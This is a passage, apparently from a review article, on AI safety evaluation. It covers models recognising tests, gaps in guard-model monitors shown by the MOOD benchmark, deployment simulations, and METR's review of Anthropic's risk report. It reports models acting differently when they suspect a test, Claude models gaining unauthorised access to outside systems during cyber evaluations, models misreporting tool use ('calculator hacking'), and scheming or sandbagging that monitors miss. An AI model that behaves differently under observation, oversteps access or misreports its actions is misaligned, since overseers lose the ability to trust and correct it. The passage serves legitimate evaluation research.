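When asked, the model could identify nearly every test, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, as the much lower figures for the mathematics test show. But a model may also notice a test without mentioning it, so the figures for written reasoning may be too low.

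The bound of Ben-David and colleagues shows why the first column matters. A model that always behaves safely and one that behaves safely only on inputs that GPT-5.2 would classify as tests would differ on 0.01 per cent of the scheming tests and 94.62 per cent of real conversations. If the evaluator can't rule out the second model, half the divergence between the test and deployment is at least 94.6 percentage points, so the bound barely limits the error rate in deployment. This is a worst case, and nothing in the data suggests that GPT-5.2 behaves this way.

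There is less evidence about how recognition changes behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a test, the mention was judged to affect its decisions more often in alignment evaluations than in simulated real use. Anthropic's audits can also detect recognition that a model doesn't mention, because they use tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means awareness of the test appears to have shaped a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36, 35 and 32 per cent for three earlier models.

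As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that suspecting a test has on a model's behavior. The model might be more careful than usual, in which case an audit would understate the risk in deployment. It might instead take fewer precautions because it thinks nobody can get hurt, and the audit would then overstate the risk.

The most direct way to measure the effect is with counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a scenario that differ only in the cues that it is a test. Comparing transcripts with and without signs of awareness is less reliable, because the scenarios that models recognise as tests may also be more extreme.

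### Stranger scenarios look more like tests

For most of the tests described so far, the designer can learn more by moving further from the training data. But if a model can recognise tests, a stranger scenario may also look less like real use to it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists recognisability among the weaknesses of hand-written and adversarial prompts. Evaluators still need such prompts to study serious situations that hardly ever occur in ordinary use.

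Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it classifies as real and 1 per cent of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of the test cases, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 per cent. If the designer makes the scenario more extreme and recognition rises to 95 per cent, the measured rate falls to about 1.5 per cent. The model now looks safer, although it would behave no better in a real version of either scenario. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real cases for tests, its rate in deployment is about 9.6 per cent. A designer should therefore report both the score and how often the model recognised the test.

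According to an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models come to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and this seems to happen in real use as well as in simulations. If a model mistakes unusual real events for tests, its behaviour in tests may predict its behaviour in those events better than the calculation suggests.

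A model that treats a real situation as a test can be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

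### Testing the monitors

Developers can also use a second model, often called a guard model, to monitor conversations for unsafe behaviour after release. Guard models learn from examples of safe and unsafe conversations, so they may miss failures unlike those examples. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD, a benchmark that tests how well monitors catch such failures. The paper defines out-of-distribution alignment failures as safety failures that arise from unusual prompts or responses that developers did not foresee.

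Existing guard models have trained on large collections of known failures, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a restricted set of 85,164 labelled conversations. For some of the other monitors they tried, they added general examples of following instructions. They left seven types of failure out of the training data and used them as test sets. In one, the model tells the user that a tool worked when it had returned an error.

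They then audited the split. For each test set, they described the property meant to make it new, and another language model checked samples of the test and training conversations against that description. The table shows the percentage of conversations that matched the description, followed by the percentage of unsafe conversations that the monitors caught. The monitors are based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and each is set to flag 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations.

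| Type of failure | Matches in test set | Matches in guard training set | Caught by guard model | Caught by guard model and OOD detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 98.0 | 2.9 | 46.3 | 70.0 |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 99.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Hidden use of tools | 100.0 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 99.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
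| Scheming | 100.0 | 0.4 | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 100.0 | 0.3 | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Controlling the user | 92.8 | 7.8 | 82.7 | 89.7 |

The guard model caught 90.8 per cent of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but an average of 31.3 per cent across the seven new types. Adding two OOD detectors raised that average to 39.2 per cent. One measures how improbable the text is, and the other how far the guard model's internal representation of a conversation is from those of safe training examples. In another family of models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors did about as well as a 32-billion-parameter one without them.

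The detectors can also flag harmless conversations just because they are unfamiliar. When the combined monitor used only the detector based on internal representations, it flagged 98.4 per cent of safe conversations in Swahili. After the researchers added 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data, that fell to 7.6 per cent. This fix needs few examples, but it only works for kinds of conversation that the developer already knows about.

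The audit is unusually thorough, but its evidence of novelty is weakest for controlling behaviour. If the sample was representative, the judge would have matched about 6,600 of the guard model's training conversations to this type. Feng and colleagues attribute most matches in the training data to mistakes by the judge. Still, the guard model did best on controlling behaviour, as we would expect if some matches were real. The audit also doesn't cover the data that Gemma learned from before the guard training, though Feng and colleagues argue that models mostly learn which behaviour is unsafe at this later stage.

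They also tested whether more varied training data would solve the problem. Six guard models, each trained on one additional type of failure, together caught 58 per cent of the scheming conversations. A single guard model trained on all six types caught 82 per cent. For extreme flattery, the six models caught 59 per cent and the single model caught 58 per cent, so combining the types brought no benefit. Success on D2 was therefore a good sign for only some versions of D3.

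MOOD can only include failures that its designers could describe. In its scheming conversations, for instance, the model writes that it has a hidden goal and should avoid detection, so a model that schemed without writing this down would not fit the category. The benchmark could also miss a model that deliberately does mediocre work, since each transcript might look both safe and ordinary, or a harmful plan spread over many individually harmless conversations.

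### Evaluations built from real conversations

A designer can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real conversations. OpenAI calls its version of this method Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
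3. Use an AI grader to count known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit to look for new kinds.
4. After release, repeat the measurements on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

They applied this to four releases of GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.38 per cent for real ones.

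The researchers compared the simulation's forecasts with an older evaluation made of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the older evaluation in 7.

The simulation did less well against the simple forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer does not know in advance which categories will change that much.

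The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, rather than to changes in what users asked. They also found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This result is encouraging, but it concerns only one fairly common behaviour, and they ran the audit after the fact.

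Outsiders can use the same method with public conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI data.

The method has several gaps as a pre-release test. It covers only the next response, so it does not show how users will adapt to the new model. The main study left out business customers, software that connects to the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The method also reveals little about new abilities, because old conversations contain no requests that depend on them. Models that use tools are harder to test, because a model that edits files or sends messages needs something to act on, and letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate study of coding tasks inside OpenAI, another model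 imitated the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool use, an AI judge could barely distinguish the results from real ones.

Rare failures are also hard to find, as with any random sample. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

Some failures will therefore appear only after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) acknowledges this and proposes using reasoning models to find such failures from how users respond. Developers can then turn these failures into tests. OpenAI did this after incidents led it to pause internal use of a model built for long tasks, and it reports that improving the model's results on the new tests made it safer when it returned to use. Such tests are realistic, but they are based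 on failures that have already happened.

### An outside review of Anthropic's evidence

A developer's argument that a model is safe usually combines evaluations with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

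METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had raised a similar concern in its March 2026 review of an earlier report, Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the assessment of the model's behaviour was, partly because the model might recognise tests (METR, 2026).

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the newer report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and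 based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A reassuring test result is weaker evidence of low risk if the models may have recognised the test. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10 per cent belief that the risk is high, and that an assessment gives a reassuring result 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low. If it also gives one 20 per cent of the time when the risk is high, a reassuring result lowers the reviewer's belief to about 2 per cent. If that 20 per cent is instead 80 per cent, because the models recognise the tests or the tests cover the wrong situations, the belief falls only to about 9 per cent. The reviewer then has to rely on other evidence, such as the limits of the models' capabilities, and recheck it for each more capable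 model.
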